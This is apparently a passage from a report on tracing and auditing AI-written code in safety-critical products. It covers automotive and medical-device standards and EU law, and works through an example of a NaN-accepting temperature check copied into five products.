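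The clause suits compilers, which normally give the same output for the same input and settings. Its wording also seems to cover coding agents. If it does, the record would have to include the model release, the original output and probably the instructions.

Under ISO 26262 (2018), which covers road vehicles, developers must be able to trace each safety requirement to its implementation and to the evidence that verifies it. For each tool, they assess whether a malfunction could introduce an error or leave one undetected, and how likely they would be to notice. The more reliably their other checks would catch an agent's mistakes, the less they have to demonstrate about the agent itself.

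For medical devices, IEC 62304 (2006, amended in 2015) links system requirements, software requirements, tests and risk control measures. Its category "software of unknown provenance" covers generally available software that was not developed for the device, and earlier software without adequate development records, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote the code.

An agent-written function with complete records would not normally count as software of unknown provenance, but an old human-written one might. A function could also fall into this category if a team copies it from another project and loses its history. The manufacturer would then have to document its title, its maker and a unique identifier, which a fragment pasted into a larger file seldom has.

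### What EU law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products that contain software. It excludes most medical devices, road vehicles and certified aviation equipment, which have their own rules, but it covers many industrial controllers. Manufacturers must identify a product's components in a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list that covers at least the packages the product uses directly. The Act does not require them to state whether a person or a model wrote the code.

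Trent (2026) explains in *SBOMs Under Pressure* why a software bill of materials can miss code that an agent has copied. If the agent paraphrases a vulnerable library function and puts it directly into the product, the library never appears among the declared packages. The bill of materials could therefore list every package correctly and still omit the vulnerable code. Scanning the finished product instead of its source helps find packages that the build process added, but it would not reveal the paraphrased function.

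Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, with a first warning due within 24 hours. That leaves little time to work out which products contain a copy of the vulnerable code.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, but it is unclear whether this duty covers source code. The article does not mention code, but code is text in the ordinary sense and no exception excludes it, so a broad reading would include it. On a narrower reading, the article concerns content that could mislead people about its origin, and programs are rarely written to do that.

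Even on the broad reading, the marking duty does not apply when a system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter what the user supplied, which might exempt reformatting and some small refactorings. The marking has to be robust only as far as technically feasible. The duty falls on the provider of the AI system, and Article 50 does not require a manufacturer to disclose that a model wrote the code in its controller.

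### Should origin change how engineers verify code?

Many engineers would argue that code should be audited the same way whether a person or a model wrote it. A function that accepts an invalid reading is equally dangerous in either case, and the safety standards already require evidence that it meets its requirements. Much model-written code is unlabelled, so a team that relaxed its checks on unlabelled code would relax them on that code too, and would give developers a reason to leave the label out.

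The argument for considering code's origin is that components written by the same model may have correlated faults, meaning faults that tend to occur together. Critical systems often use redundant parts so one can take over if another fails. Suppose two redundant controllers each have a 1% chance of mishandling a certain kind of input. Both will fail on it one time in 10,000 if their faults are independent, but one time in 100 if the same model wrote both and made the same mistake in each. Testing each controller separately could give the same results in either case.

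The central question is how strongly faults in model-written code are correlated, and there is little evidence on it. One participant in Tang and colleagues' study said that when a model generates several similar pieces of code, they tend to be all correct or all incorrect, but this is one person's impression of an old model. Barkhordar and Thapa offer indirect support. They found that up to a third of the solutions by some pairs of models became identical once a program had removed differences in style. However, they compared the form of both correct and incorrect solutions and did not measure shared faults.

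Their result also suggests that using a different model for each controller gives less protection than it seems to. Hiring different people doesn't guarantee independence either, because they may misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way. To justify special treatment for model-written code, researchers would have to show that models share faults more often than people do.

Existing records could help test this. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) used account names, email addresses, author names and commit trailers to identify AI-written commits in 6,699 repositories, and analysed which quality issues each commit introduced or fixed. A company could do the same with its own code, sort the faults by model release, and check whether particular faults recur across unrelated projects.

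Until better evidence exists, the safer policy is to apply the same minimum standard to all code and to use origin only as a reason for additional checks. Those checks are most useful where a design relies on components being independent, such as redundant controllers or code and its tests. Knowing the origin also helps after someone finds a fault, because the same model may have introduced the same fault elsewhere.

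### One flaw in five products

Suppose a coding agent writes a 60-line Python function, in a separate file, that checks and averages temperature readings. Its range check is `not (value < low or value > high)`, which accepts NaN, the value the sensor sends when a reading fails. One failed reading makes the whole average NaN. The alarm sounds only if `average > limit`, which is false when the average is NaN, so it stays silent however hot the equipment gets.

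The company saved the agent's session, labelled the commit and signed an attestation for the file. Five product teams then copied the file:

- Product A uses an exact copy.
- Product B's team ran a formatter on it.
- Product C's team renamed the variables and added a counter.
- Product D's team restructured it by hand and happened to replace the range check with one that rejects NaN.
- Product E's team had another model refactor it, and the model preserved the behaviour, including the fault.

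After the alarm fails in product A, the company looks for the other copies. The table shows what the company would probably find with each kind of evidence, judging from the experiments described earlier. The watermark row assumes that the company had also put a 24-bit identifier into the original file.

| Evidence | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill of materials | no | no | no | no | no |
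| Label on the original commit | no | no | no | no | no |
| File hash | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Hash of the AST | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Watermark | yes | yes | doubtful | doubtful | almost never |
| Clone search | yes | yes | yes | perhaps | perhaps |
| Birthmark | yes | yes | probably | probably | perhaps |
| Test with NaN | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

The label stayed in the original repository, so the auditor can't find any of the copies by searching for it, but it does lead to the agent's session, which contains the exact output to search for. The hashes are quick and almost never give a false match, but they miss all three refactored copies.

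A clone search or a birthmark comparison can find some of those. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would also return about 50 of 50,000 unrelated functions, which is few enough to run the NaN test on each. Running the test on all 50,000 would be much harder because someone has to work out how to call each function and what it should do with a failed reading.

The test also shows that product D no longer has this particular fault, which similarity could not establish. A match with the agent's output shows only that product D's function probably derives from the flawed one. Nong and colleagues draw a related distinction between evidence that merely asserts a vulnerability and evidence that demonstrates it, such as an input that triggers the faulty behaviour. Product D needs no urgent repair, although an auditor reconstructing the incident would still want to know that its team had changed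 the check, and whether anyone recognised why the change mattered.

A sixth product could have the same fault without containing a copy if another team gave the same model a similar request and received a different function with the same range check. A clone search might miss that function. The auditor can use the saved session to identify which model release and instructions to look for in the company's other session logs, then confirm the fault with the NaN test.

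The same session helps establish responsibility. If the request did not mention failed readings, the omission began with the specification. If it included an instruction to reject them, the model did not follow that instruction, and the tests and the reviewer missed the mistake. For product E, the second model's log would show that the fault was already in the code it received.
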